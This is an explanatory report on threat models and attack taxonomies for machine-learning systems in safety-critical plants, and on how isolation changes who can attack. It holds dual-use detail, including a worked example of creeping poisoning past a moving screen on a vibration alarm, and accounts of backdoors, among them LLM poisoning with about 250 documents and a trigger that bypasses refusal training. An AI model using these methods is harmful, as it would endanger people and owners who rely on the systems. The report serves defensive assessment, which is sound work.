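# Threat models for machine-learning systems in safety-critical settings, and what isolation changes

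## What does a threat model for a safety-critical machine-learning system contain?

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer runs a training program on collected data to get a set of numbers, the parameters, which turn a new input into an output, such as "this image contains a pedestrian" or "this bearing will fail within a month". Aircraft, industrial plants, vehicles and hospitals now use such models where a wrong output can injure someone. A threat model for such a system states what needs protection, from whom, and what that attacker wants, knows and can reach. It comes before any choice of defence because a measure that stops an attacker on the internet may not stop a technician with a laptop.

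Many of the cases belong to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight US and foreign partner agencies, sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common scheme for dividing a plant's networks into layers. Level 0 contains sensors and actuators, and level 1 contains local controllers, some of which already run small pre-trained models. Level 2 contains the supervisory systems for a single process, level 3 contains those for the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5. CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The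 models that matter most for physical harm are therefore fairly modest programs that classify a signal or predict a fault.

### Safety and security

CISA strictly distinguishes safety from security. Safety means that the system does not physically harm people or property, which engineers call functional safety. Security means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. Confidentiality fails when an unauthorised person reads something, integrity when someone improperly alters it, and availability when authorised users cannot access it in time.

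A threat model for a safety-critical system should cover the physical harm an attack can cause, as well as the wrong output it produces. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite cases in which altered images led vision models to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The wrong label is a security failure, specifically one of integrity, because someone tampered with the input. It becomes a safety failure when a car acts on the label and drives into the junction. Whether that happens depends on the rest of the vehicle, because a map, another sensor or an attentive driver may still catch the error.

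Many security failures cause no physical harm. A competitor who reads a plant's process data harms the owner's business but injures no one. Loss of availability is harder to classify because its effects depend on the system. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), OT systems typically fail to a known safe state, and an event such as a lost network connection can trigger that response. An attacker who cuts the connection then stops production, but the process shuts down safely. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the same loss would deserve a different rating there.

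### The life of a model

One of CISA's fictional cases is convenient for following a model from start to finish. An owner wants warning of generator failures 30 days ahead, worked out from sensor readings and maintenance records. (The only risk on the assessment sheet is that staff replace parts too early. A missed fault looks like the worse error.)

Sensors first record data such as vibration, temperature and load over several years. Engineers clean the records and label each stretch by whether a failure followed. The developer may save time by starting from a third party's pre-trained model, and will almost certainly use someone else's training libraries. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the labels, and the developer then checks the model on separate test data. A programmer packages the model in code that prepares its inputs and turns its outputs into alarms,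 and an integrator installs the package on a controller or a server. In service, the system takes live readings and issues warnings. If accuracy falls, the developer may retrain the model on newer records. The training pipeline is everything that produces the model, up to and including packaging. The deployed model is the trained model in service, with its inputs, outputs and hardware.

Outsiders, insiders, suppliers and people near the sensors can all interfere with this chain, though at different points. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an insider as someone who uses authorised access in a way that the party granting it did not approve. An outsider has no such authorisation and starts from outside the security perimeter. A supplier delivers data, code or a finished model and may never visit the site. People near the sensors fit Shirey's scheme badly, because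 they can warm a thermometer or repaint a road sign without using the computer system. Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a survey from a Japanese national research institute, point out that some data sources have no manager, such as the roadside from which an autonomous car takes its images.

The table applies the survey's approach, which asks who provides each asset and could therefore tamper with it, to the generator.

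| Stage | What is there to touch | Who could touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sensors, stored readings | A person near the sensors; an insider; an outsider who breaks into the store |
| Labelling and cleaning | The dataset, including the test data | A data supplier; an insider; an outsider who breaks in |
| Training | Pre-trained model, libraries, training code, parameters | A supplier of any of these; an insider; an outsider who exploits a flaw in a library |
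| Packaging and installation | The model file and the code around it | A supplier or integrator; an insider; an outsider who intercepts the delivery |
| Use | Live readings, queries, the device itself | A person near the sensors; an operator; an outsider with a route to the inputs |
| Retraining | New readings, new labels, new parameters | Everyone who could touch the earlier stages, now with a system in service |

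An attacker who can alter training records can often alter test records too, as Kawamoto and colleagues observe. The developer's check before release may then miss the damage.

Supply arrangements vary widely. Kawamoto and colleagues list twelve assets across the life of a system and ask who provides each one. Four assets have one possible provider, six have two and two have three, which makes 2⁶ × 3² = 576 combinations (the survey rounds this to about 500). A plant that labels its own data and buys its model has different potential attackers from a plant that does the reverse, so a threat model copied from another plant will probably list the wrong ones.

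### The parts of a threat model

A threat model first lists the assets. Following the ISO 27000 series of security standards, Kawamoto and colleagues define an asset as anything of value to the organisation that therefore requires protection. This includes datasets, parameters, live readings and alarms. In a safety-critical system, the list also has to include the people near the machine, whom IT inventories leave out.

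The threat model next describes the attacker by position (outsider, insider, supplier, or person near the sensors) and means. Shirey defines attack potential as the perceived likelihood that an attack would succeed if launched, judged from the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. The threat model lists the attacker's goal separately. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals by the property the attacker wants to break: availability, integrity, or privacy, which in their usage also covers secrets about the model itself.

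Access is what the attacker can reach or change. The attacker may control some of the training data (with or without the labels), the parameters, the source code, or the inputs the deployed system receives. Other attackers may only be able to send queries and read the answers.

A threat model includes the attacker's knowledge of the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues also require a white-box attacker to know the training data, but for Kawamoto and colleagues the architecture and parameters are enough. Gray-box access covers anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Analysts study the white-box case largely because it is the worst one, and a defence that survives it should survive weaker attackers.

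Kawamoto and colleagues also divide black-box attackers into interactive and blind. An interactive attacker can send many inputs to the model and learn from the responses, which is called an oracle attack. A blind attacker cannot query the model and has to prepare a malicious input on another model, hoping it also works on the target. This sometimes succeeds, so isolating a system by cutting off queries makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

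An attacker can know a system without having access to it, or have access without knowledge, though people easily confuse the two. Someone who buys the same controller and takes it apart may learn every parameter and still have no way into the plant, while a cleaner may stand next to the sensor every night and know nothing about the model. An attacker who lacks one or the other often has to begin with an ordinary break-in, which Kawamoto and colleagues call a pre-attack. For example, the attacker might exploit a flaw in a training library to plant a backdoor, or steal the parameters through unauthorised access before crafting inputs to attack the model.

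A complete threat model for the generator might start with the assets, which are the failure warning and the staff it protects in the generator hall. The attacker is a contractor who services the vibration sensors, and his goal is to hide a worn bearing until the machine breaks. He has black-box knowledge, since he sees the warnings on the operators' screen but has never seen the model's parameters. He has physical access to the sensor but no network access. If the attacker were instead the vendor of the pre-trained model, both knowledge and access would change completely, even if the goal stayed the same.

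### Four attacks in brief

Security assessments of these systems usually cover poisoning, evasion, model inversion and model stealing. An email spam filter, for example, can be attacked in all four ways.

Poisoning is altering training data, or a model under development, so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, a spammer can poison a spam filter by getting junk mail labelled as legitimate in its training data. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The spammer has installed one if the filter works normally except when a message contains a particular odd phrase.

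An evasion attack alters the input to a deployed model, but not the model itself, so that the output is wrong. For example, a spammer might misspell the words that a spam filter uses to identify spam.

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to reconstruct information about its training data. Here, that might include names or phrases from the private mail on which the developer trained the filter. In model stealing, an attacker obtains a working copy of the model. The attacker can send the filter thousands of messages and train an imitation on its verdicts, or copy the parameter file. Vassilev and colleagues call closely related attacks data reconstruction and model extraction, and published taxonomies differ in other ways too.

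Poisoning happens while a model is being trained or retrained, and the other three attacks target a finished model. A backdoor attacker must act at both stages, first planting the behaviour in training and later presenting the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the deployed model's inputs.

### Degrees of isolation

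Isolation means removing or restricting a system's connections to outside networks. An assessor learns little from the word "isolated" alone, because it can describe anything from a system behind a well-configured firewall to one with no outside connections at all.

In a segmented network, the owner divides the machines into zones and lets only authorised traffic pass between them, usually through firewalls. NIST recommends rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a controller at level 1. Data still moves in both directions, and the protection depends on how good the rules are. Owners differ most in how they handle outbound traffic, which NIST suggests restricting as tightly as inbound traffic.

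A one-way gateway enforces the restriction in hardware rather than by a rule. NIST defines a *unidirectional gateway* as hardware that can pass data from one network to another but is physically unable to send anything back, combined with software that replicates databases and emulates servers. NIST's *Data Diode* entry treats the two names as synonyms. A plant can use an outward-facing gateway to publish its readings without letting commands return through it, and a secret network can use an inward-facing one to import data without leaking any through it. For AI, CISA prefers the outward arrangement, in which the plant pushes data to the model and the model has no persistent connection into the plant. This suits a model that advises, but a model that controls a valve must sit on the valve's side of the gateway or have another path back to it.

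An air gap is the absence of any network connection. The standard definition requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that people move any data between them by hand, for example by copying it to a USB drive or similar device and carrying it over (TechTarget, *air gap (air gapping)*). The definition's wording predates some modern concerns. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) was replying to a proposal on an industry mailing list to add "or wirelessly", and expected that nobody could overcome a true air gap without physical manipulation.

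An air-gapped plant may contain hundreds of machines that exchange data freely over an internal network. A stand-alone device has no such network. Its sensor, model and output sit in a single unit, and an attacker can get in only through the sensor, the casing or whatever port the service engineer uses.

Safety requirements and commercial pressure, as well as security, affect which of these degrees of isolation owners choose. According to NIST, safety requirements may call for physical separation where logical separation would otherwise be enough. Commercial pressure favors less isolation. CISA warns that some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function, and tells owners to ask vendors whether the product can run on the premises without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

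### Frozen and retrained models

A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at release. An attacker who wants to poison it has to reach the training pipeline before release or replace the model file afterwards. A false reading during operation can cause a wrong output at that moment, but it does not change the model's parameters.

If the owner retrains a model in service, the same sensor reading serves as an input today and a training example next month. The person near the sensors, who could previously attempt only evasion, can now attempt poisoning as well. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore count the data source and the dataset for "additional learning" as separate assets with their own managers and suppliers. They add that developers who collect training data directly from an outside environment may be unable to exclude poisoned records. Their taxonomy leaves online learning, where a model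 updates as data arrives, to future work, although these designs give developers the least time for checks.

Freezing a model creates its own risks. The model can become less accurate as the plant changes. CISA lists reduced safety among the consequences of this drift and recommends refining models with new operational technology (OT) data. The same guidance tells owners to add data poisoning to their threat models. An attacker who obtains a copy of a frozen model can also spend months preparing a deceptive input, which should keep working until the next release.

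Some owners will compromise by having the vendor retrain the model elsewhere and deliver a new frozen version from time to time. Each delivery exposes the plant to anything that has gone wrong in the vendor's pipeline since the last one, and if the plant is air-gapped, someone has to carry the new version in on a drive. Retraining on site removes the need for these deliveries but puts the training pipeline, including its labels and unguarded sensors, inside the air gap.

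## How do security assessments classify attacks on machine-learning systems?

An assessor checking the generator's threat model for gaps will probably start from a published list of attacks. These lists differ because some sort attacks by what the attacker wants and others by what the attacker does to the model. As a result, model theft has two entries in one list and no entry of its own in another.

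### What each list sorts by

The most detailed taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative systems, which produce text or images. It describes each attack by the stage of the model's life at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The main headings are based on the attacker's goals (availability, integrity and privacy), with a separate heading for supply-chain attacks. The generative half adds misuse, in which someone gets around a developer's restrictions on a model. Many entries in that half concern malicious instructions typed into a prompt or hidden in a document. Predictive systems still made up most industrial uses when the taxonomy came out in March 2025, so someone assessing a plant controller can usually skip the generative half.

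Sorting attacks by goal puts some techniques in more than one place. Model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the parameters directly, is listed three times because it can serve three goals. But sorting by goal also includes an attack that is not among the usual four. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model take far longer to answer, which requires only the ability to send queries. If a model has to stop a press within milliseconds, a late answer could injure someone just as a wrong one could, so an assessor who works from the usual four should add this attack.

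The EU's cybersecurity agency drew up a looser list. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) has six threats: evasion, poisoning, oracle attacks, disclosure of the model or data, compromise of a component such as a software library, and failure or malfunction. Under these it places seven sub-threats, which include human error and staff who fail to report incidents, so the list covers more than attacks. ENISA marks each entry against ten stages of a model's life. Evasion and oracle attacks occur only at the last stage, when the model is in service, while poisoning can occur at eight of the ten. (The two exceptions are model testing and evaluation. An assessor should probably check those stages anyway, since test records are often just as exposed.)

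The European aviation regulator, EASA, builds on ENISA's list in its concept paper on machine learning but picks out three attacks for applicants to consider: evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. It mentions model extraction only as a possible result of an oracle attack and does not list inversion separately. This is probably because EASA asks about information-security risks that affect safety, and a leaked training set does not by itself endanger an aircraft. EASA warns applicants not to treat an oracle attack as merely a loss of intellectual property, since the attacker can use what they learn to prepare a more serious attack.

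Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act names five groups: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to support that article. Their draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), keeps the same five groups and adds a clause on generative models. It went out for comment in May 2026, so the wording may change. Model flaws fit poorly with the other groups because they are weaknesses that exist whether or not anyone attacks, and they belong in a list of ways an attacker can get in.

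MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by the steps of a whole attack campaign, such as reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration. It therefore includes ordinary break-ins alongside attacks on the model, unlike most of the other lists.

### Where the lists disagree

The table leaves out ATLAS, whose steps do not correspond to single attacks. Model stealing has two rows because the lists treat its two routes differently.

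| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues | ENISA | EASA | CEN/CLC draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Availability, integrity and supply chain | Poisoning | Poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
| Evasion | Integrity | Evasion | Evasion | Adversarial attacks or model evasion |
| Model inversion | Privacy (data reconstruction) | Oracle | Not listed separately | Confidentiality attack |
| Model stealing by queries | Privacy (model extraction) | Oracle | Possible result of an oracle attack | Confidentiality attack (model theft) |
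| Model stealing by copying the file | Left to ordinary cybersecurity | Model disclosure | Not listed separately | Confidentiality attack (model theft) |

The lists treat evasion the same way and poisoning nearly the same way. They differ on theft because some name an attack by its method, such as an oracle attack, and others by its result, such as a stolen model, which an attacker can also get in other ways. In a footnote, ENISA accepts that oracle attacks could count as a form of disclosure and explains that it separated the two to cover both adequately.

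In a connected system, it makes little difference whether model stealing is classed as an oracle attack or separately, since many thieves would use the query interface anyway. It matters in an isolated system, where an assessor who works only from EASA's three categories could see that outsiders can no longer send queries, mark oracle attacks as dealt with, and never ask who keeps a copy of the parameter file. It is safer to treat stealing as a separate attack, with querying and copying as two routes to it.

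CEN/CLC defines model theft to include both routes. But the draft classes model theft as a confidentiality attack, and according to a note there, such attacks exploit the system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces. Copying a file from a backup drive exploits none of these. The drafters may resolve this inconsistency before the planned publication in January 2027.

The draft also broadens data poisoning to include data that a finished model uses in service. For example, an attacker might edit a stored table of normal values that a frozen model compares with live vibration. This is poisoning under the draft's definition but evasion under the definitions used here, because the attacker has altered what the model receives, not its training. Either label works, as long as the assessor does not rule out poisoning because the model is frozen and then overlook the table.

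The draft also describes model deserialisation attacks, which fit none of the four categories. In these attacks, someone hides malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when the system loads the file. The model may still make good predictions. A plant that receives new models on a USB drive should include this attack in its list of threats.

Vassilev and colleagues, ENISA and CEN/CLC largely leave attacks on the surrounding computers and networks to other standards. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but in an isolated system, an attacker often has to break into those computers or networks before attempting an attack on the model.

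### Sorting by access

Isolation changes what an attacker can reach, but not what the attacker wants or how much harm a successful attack would do, so a list of attacks sorted by goal looks the same whether or not the system is isolated. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) list the access and knowledge an attacker needs for each of 21 attack techniques, which suits isolated systems better. The table gives six of these techniques.

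| Technique | Access needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion using the model's decisions | Sending queries and reading decisions | The general task |
| Evasion prepared on a substitute model | Data similar to the training data; a few queries | The task and the statistical properties of the data |
| Poisoning prepared on a substitute model | As above, plus writing to the training data | As above |
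| Black-box data reconstruction | Sending queries and reading outputs | Limited information about the task |
| Model extraction | Sending queries and reading outputs | Limited knowledge of the training task |
| Theft through a break-in | The model file or the data itself | Whatever the break-in requires |

For each attacker in the threat model, an assessor can go down the middle column and check which kinds of access the attacker would still have once the system is isolated. For example, the contractor who services the generator's vibration sensors can disturb a reading and then look at the operators' screen, which gives him a slow and conspicuous form of query access. He can reach the training data only if the owner retrains the model on live readings. Even then he doesn't control the labels, so he would have to attempt what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning.

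Before being applied to a plant, the lists should be corrected to separate the ability to deliver an input from the ability to see the output. Bitton and colleagues include control of sensor data among their kinds of access, but they describe all five evasion techniques as requiring query access instead, because the attacker has to submit the altered input somehow. Someone who can submit an input over the internet can usually read the output too, but a person who holds a printed pattern in front of a plant's camera may never see how the model responded.

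Bitton and colleagues also turn their lists into scores. Eight experts in security and machine-learning attacks compared attributes in pairs, judging, for example, whether similar data or sensor data is harder to access, and by how much. The researchers converted the answers into weights with the analytic hierarchy process, a standard method for group decisions. The experts agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's W of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They judged the deployed model's file hardest to access, and sensor data and similar data easy. Query-based model extraction and two kinds of black-box evasion got the highest scores. Poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker has to write to the training data.

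The paper's term "severity score" is misleading, because the attacker's access and knowledge count for more in the score than the consequences do. The score is closer to a measure of attack feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry out the attack. A low score for poisoning therefore does not mean that a poisoned model does little harm. The low score also does not apply to an employee who labels training data, because that person already has the access that the experts considered so hard to get.

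The attack graph in the same paper handles such cases better. An attack graph shows the steps that lead to an attacker's goal and the conditions for each step. MulVAL is an open-source program that builds these graphs from network scans and databases of known software flaws. Bitton and colleagues extended it so that one graph can include both ordinary break-ins and attacks on models. Under their rules, evasion by queries has five conditions and poisoning through a substitute model has ten. One of the ten is that the owner keeps retraining the model, so freezing the model blocks that attack path.

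Their worked example is a company that offers predictions over the internet and retrains its model every hour. The risk of a path is the impact of the attack multiplied by the likelihood of each step that exploits a weakness:

- **Evasion by queries:** 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20. The attacker needs only the public prediction service.
- **Poisoning from outside:** 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10. The attacker breaks into the web server, then into the database that holds the training data, and then has to make the poisoning work.

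The company should therefore deal with evasion first, although poisoning has twice the impact (0.66 against 0.33).

Suppose the company now disconnects from the internet, which closes both paths to outsiders. An employee who can already write to the database does not need either break-in, so the same formula gives 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.23 for poisoning. Evasion by that employee stays at 0.20. Fewer people can now attack, and poisoning has replaced evasion as the higher priority. Bitton and colleagues do not work out this case, but it shows how their method can be applied to an isolated system.

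It would be a mistake to rely on the exact decimals, because 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 are a three-step scale borrowed from an older scoring system for software flaws rather than derived from counts of attacks on models. The paper's equation and worked example are also inconsistent about whether 0.35 belongs to high-performing or low-performing attacks, though the example makes more sense. Bitton and colleagues modelled their typical system on the machine-learning platforms of Uber and Google, which have little in common with a controller in a generator hall. The lists of conditions should apply to a plant much better than the scores do.

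### What outsiders can reach in practice

Eight experts' opinions about which access is hard to get are a weak basis for an assessment. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 AI practitioners about access. They recruited the participants between April and July 2023 through social media, professional chat groups and direct messages. The participants, who were unpaid, filled in an anonymous form of 43 questions, and 201 of them answered every question. The published access figures concern third parties, meaning anyone other than the company's employees and clients.

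About a third of participants (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and read the outputs, but not access the model or training data. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to the training data, inputs, model or outputs. Another quarter left at least one of the questions about access blank, so the true shares may be higher.

Outsiders had the access needed for black-box evasion in 34.6% of cases and for stealing a model through queries in 35.3%. White-box evasion, which also requires access to the model itself, was possible in only 4.1%, and backdoors in 4.7%. At least for outsiders, these figures match the broad order given by Bitton and colleagues' experts, with queries fairly easy to send and the model file and training data hard to reach.

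Research papers often assume more access than this. Of the 40 model-stealing papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, 25 need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of participants set a limit in that range. Roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit. The mismatch is similar for poisoning. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker alters 10 to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of participants took a share of that size from public sources, and most of those who answered took less or more.

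For isolated systems, the most useful figures are about where data and software come from. Of all participants, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data. Of this group, only 47.1% used no public data, and about 17% took more than half of their training data from public sources. An attacker could have altered that public data before the company collected it. Among all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties and 88.8% used open-source code. An air gap around the finished system does not remove these risks. Companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

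The survey leaves a gap for anyone assessing an isolated plant because it measures what strangers can reach. The relevant attackers in such a plant are employees, suppliers and anyone who can get near the sensors. The answers are self-reported, so they cover only the routes practitioners know about. The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and Grosse and colleagues put its margin of error at around 6%.

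### Attacks outside the laboratory

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, distinguishes between attacks that are possible and attacks that people actually carry out. A gradient tells an attacker how to change each part of an input to increase the model's error, and much of the research on evasion calculates or estimates it. Grosse and colleagues cite the paper for the argument that attacks in practice do not currently need the complexity found in academic work, and that attackers weigh costs against benefits as defenders do. On this view, someone who wants to hide a worn bearing would sooner loosen the sensor than train a substitute model, and a threat model that lists only the sophisticated version of each attack would miss the simpler one.

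Few incidents are on record. Grosse and colleagues refer to earlier reports of both poisoning and evasion in practice, and suggest that researchers may have found so few cases partly because only a small share of systems is exposed. Victims may also fail to notice attacks. The survey asked participants how likely they were to notice one, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale in a way that made them unusable. Because nobody knows what fraction of incidents becomes known, the low count is weak evidence of safety.

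The case studies in MITRE ATLAS are good evidence that a technique works on a real product. They cannot be used to calculate how often attacks occur, because the catalogue mixes real incidents with researchers' demonstration attacks and there is no matching record of the systems that nobody attacked. Vassilev and colleagues stated in 2025 that researchers and attackers had demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions and that the impact of these attacks was steadily increasing, but did not quantify the trend.

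Very little of this evidence is about safety-critical systems. In Grosse and colleagues' sample, 9.2% of participants' companies were in the automotive industry or supplied it, and 15.5% were in healthcare. Some of the rest may have worked on industrial plants or aircraft, but Grosse and colleagues don't break down the results by sector, and the healthcare figure doesn't separate appointment planners from infusion pumps. The closest group to isolated systems is the 25.1% who gave outsiders no access, but that group could include a bank's internal forecasting tool as well as a turbine controller.

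## How does poisoning work, and what access does it need?

In most poisoning attacks, the attacker changes only the training data, and the owner's own training run turns that change into a faulty model. Researchers therefore describe poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels. The owner solves the inner problem by training:

θ(P) = the parameters θ that minimise L(D ∪ P, θ)

The attacker solves the outer one by choosing the poisoned records P so as to maximise A(θ(P)).

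Here D is the clean data, L is the training error, and A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker's goal. A can be the error on all inputs, on one chosen input, or on any input that carries a trigger. The attacker's access limits which records P can contain.

Finding an exact solution requires retraining the model for every candidate P, which takes too much computation for a large neural network. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a common workaround in which the attacker optimises the poison against a substitute model trained on similar data. Many backdoor attacks skip the optimisation, and the attacker just stamps a pattern on some images and changes their labels.

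### An alarm threshold

Both levels can be solved by hand for a simple alarm. Suppose an alarm on a vibration sensor sounds when a reading exceeds the mean of past readings plus three standard deviations, and the owner trains it by recalculating this threshold from time to time. With 1,000 readings, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is 100 + 3 × 2 = 106.

The contractor who services the sensor wants a worn bearing to go unnoticed. Before the next recalculation he adds 50 readings of 112, which then make up 4.8% of the data. The mean rises to 100.57 and the standard deviation to 3.22, so the threshold becomes about 110.2. A bearing that vibrates at 109 no longer sets off the alarm.

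In general, if a share p of the data lies a distance d above the old mean μ, and σ is the old standard deviation, the new threshold is

μ + pd + 3√((1 − p)σ² + p(1 − p)d²).

This grows with d, so the attacker's best choice is the highest reading the owner will accept.

The owner might respond by screening out every reading above 106 before recalculating. The contractor then supplies 50 readings of 105.9, which pass the screen and raise the threshold to about 107.2. The screen now accepts readings up to 107.2, so he supplies 50 more at 107.1 and gets 108.6, then 50 at 108.5 and gets 110.2. It takes him three rounds instead of one to reach the same threshold. (New clean readings between rounds would slow the drift. Discarding old readings would speed it up.)

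The screen fails because it moves with the threshold it is supposed to protect. A fixed ceiling from the bearing's design data would stop the drift there. Another option is to use statistics that extreme values hardly affect. Vassilev and colleagues cite a network traffic detector in which Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. The alarm could use the median and this measure, scaled to give the same threshold of 106 on clean, normally distributed readings. The first 50 poisoned readings would then raise the threshold only to about 106.5, whether they were at 112 or 105.9, and all 150 would raise it to about 107.6.

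Testing the new threshold on normal readings would not reveal the attack. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms, so the alarm would appear to have improved. To detect the attack, the owner needs to test the threshold on recordings of real faults, stored where the contractor cannot edit them.

Real industrial detectors have the same weakness. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor plants for cyberattacks. Owners retrain them on operating data because the monitored signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector later accepts a real attack as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that earlier studies concentrated on detectors that learn continuously, and that much less is known about contamination of the "normal" records developers use to train detectors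 offline.

The documented incidents also involve models that kept learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues report that users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016, that attackers sent mass emails to poison Gmail's spam filter, and that altered ransomware samples led the VirusTotal service to misclassify a ransomware family.

### Other goals and other routes

An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on all inputs. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training records the wrong labels. The attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the data, and the damage usually shows up in ordinary test scores unless the attacker has also altered the test data. A developer would probably reject such a model before release. The attack is more dangerous at a site that retrains its model automatically and deploys the new version without testing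 it.

A targeted attack changes the model's output for one or a few inputs chosen in advance and leaves its other outputs unchanged. Cinà and colleagues illustrate one method, feature collision, with pictures of parrots and dogs. The attacker adds faint noise to a parrot picture until the model's inner layers represent it almost exactly as they represent a particular dog picture. The altered picture still looks like a parrot and has the correct label. After training on it, the model classifies the dog picture as a parrot. The method works only if the developer leaves those inner layers unchanged, as some do when they fine-tune a pre-trained model (train it further on their own data).

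The attacker does not need to alter the dog when the system is in service. In a plant, an attacker who can predict the input, such as the vibration pattern of one ageing machine, may therefore not have to return after the poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks on a whole subpopulation, such as all records that share certain features, and cite a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that a general defence against these attacks is impossible.

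The parrot picture is an example of clean-label poisoning, the only kind available to an attacker who, like the contractor, can alter records but not their labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than backdoors for which the attacker can also change the labels.

Someone who can reach the model itself does not need the data. In TrojNN, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker takes a finished network, works out a trigger that suits it, and retrains it on outside data to respond to that trigger. Other attackers change the network's structure, or the random numbers that the training program uses. (Malicious code hidden in the model file is a separate problem.)

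Most research on direct tampering concerns federated learning, where several sites train a shared model and each sends parameter updates instead of data. A dishonest site can submit a poisoned update. An attacker usually has to control a large percentage of the sites to lower the shared model's accuracy. Planting a backdoor takes fewer sites, but later training tends to erase it unless the dishonest sites keep taking part.

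### Backdoors, and how much data they take

Gu and colleagues introduced backdoor poisoning in 2017 with the BadNets attack. As Cinà and colleagues describe it, the victim pays an outside company to train a traffic-sign classifier. The company puts a yellow sticker on some of the stop signs in the training images and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained classifier identifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. The attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model, because any network flexible enough to learn the signs can also learn the sticker.

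Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a similar backdoor into a classifier of handwritten digits and published the numbers. They stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 training images and labelled all of these as sevens. The model then classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, against 98.62% for a model without the backdoor, and read 99.86% of stamped digits as sevens. A buyer who compared the two models on clean test images would have preferred the poisoned one. (The paper also says that 44,000 clean images remained, which would fit 6,000 poisoned images better than 600.)

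Outsiders can plant poisoned records if the developer collects data from the web. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, which Carlini and colleagues exploited in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). An attacker who takes over an address after the list appears can serve a different picture to everyone who downloads the dataset later. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the attack could poison 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or roughly 40,000 images, for about $60.

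Whether 0.01% is a lot depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of records. Many earlier studies of large language models assumed a fixed share, which made larger models look safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned records. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, including 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

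Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in 400 to 900 random tokens. The goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect as a rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise above 50 as success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

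The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The vibration alarm differs because its mean and standard deviation are averages over all the readings, so clean data dilutes the poison. If its owner had 100,000 past readings instead of 1,000, the 50 readings at 112 would raise the threshold only from 106 to about 106.06. A backdoor probably resists dilution because the trigger occurs in almost no clean record, so adding clean records does little to counteract it. An assessor should therefore ask for both the number and the percentage of untrusted records, particularly if the model is a neural network.

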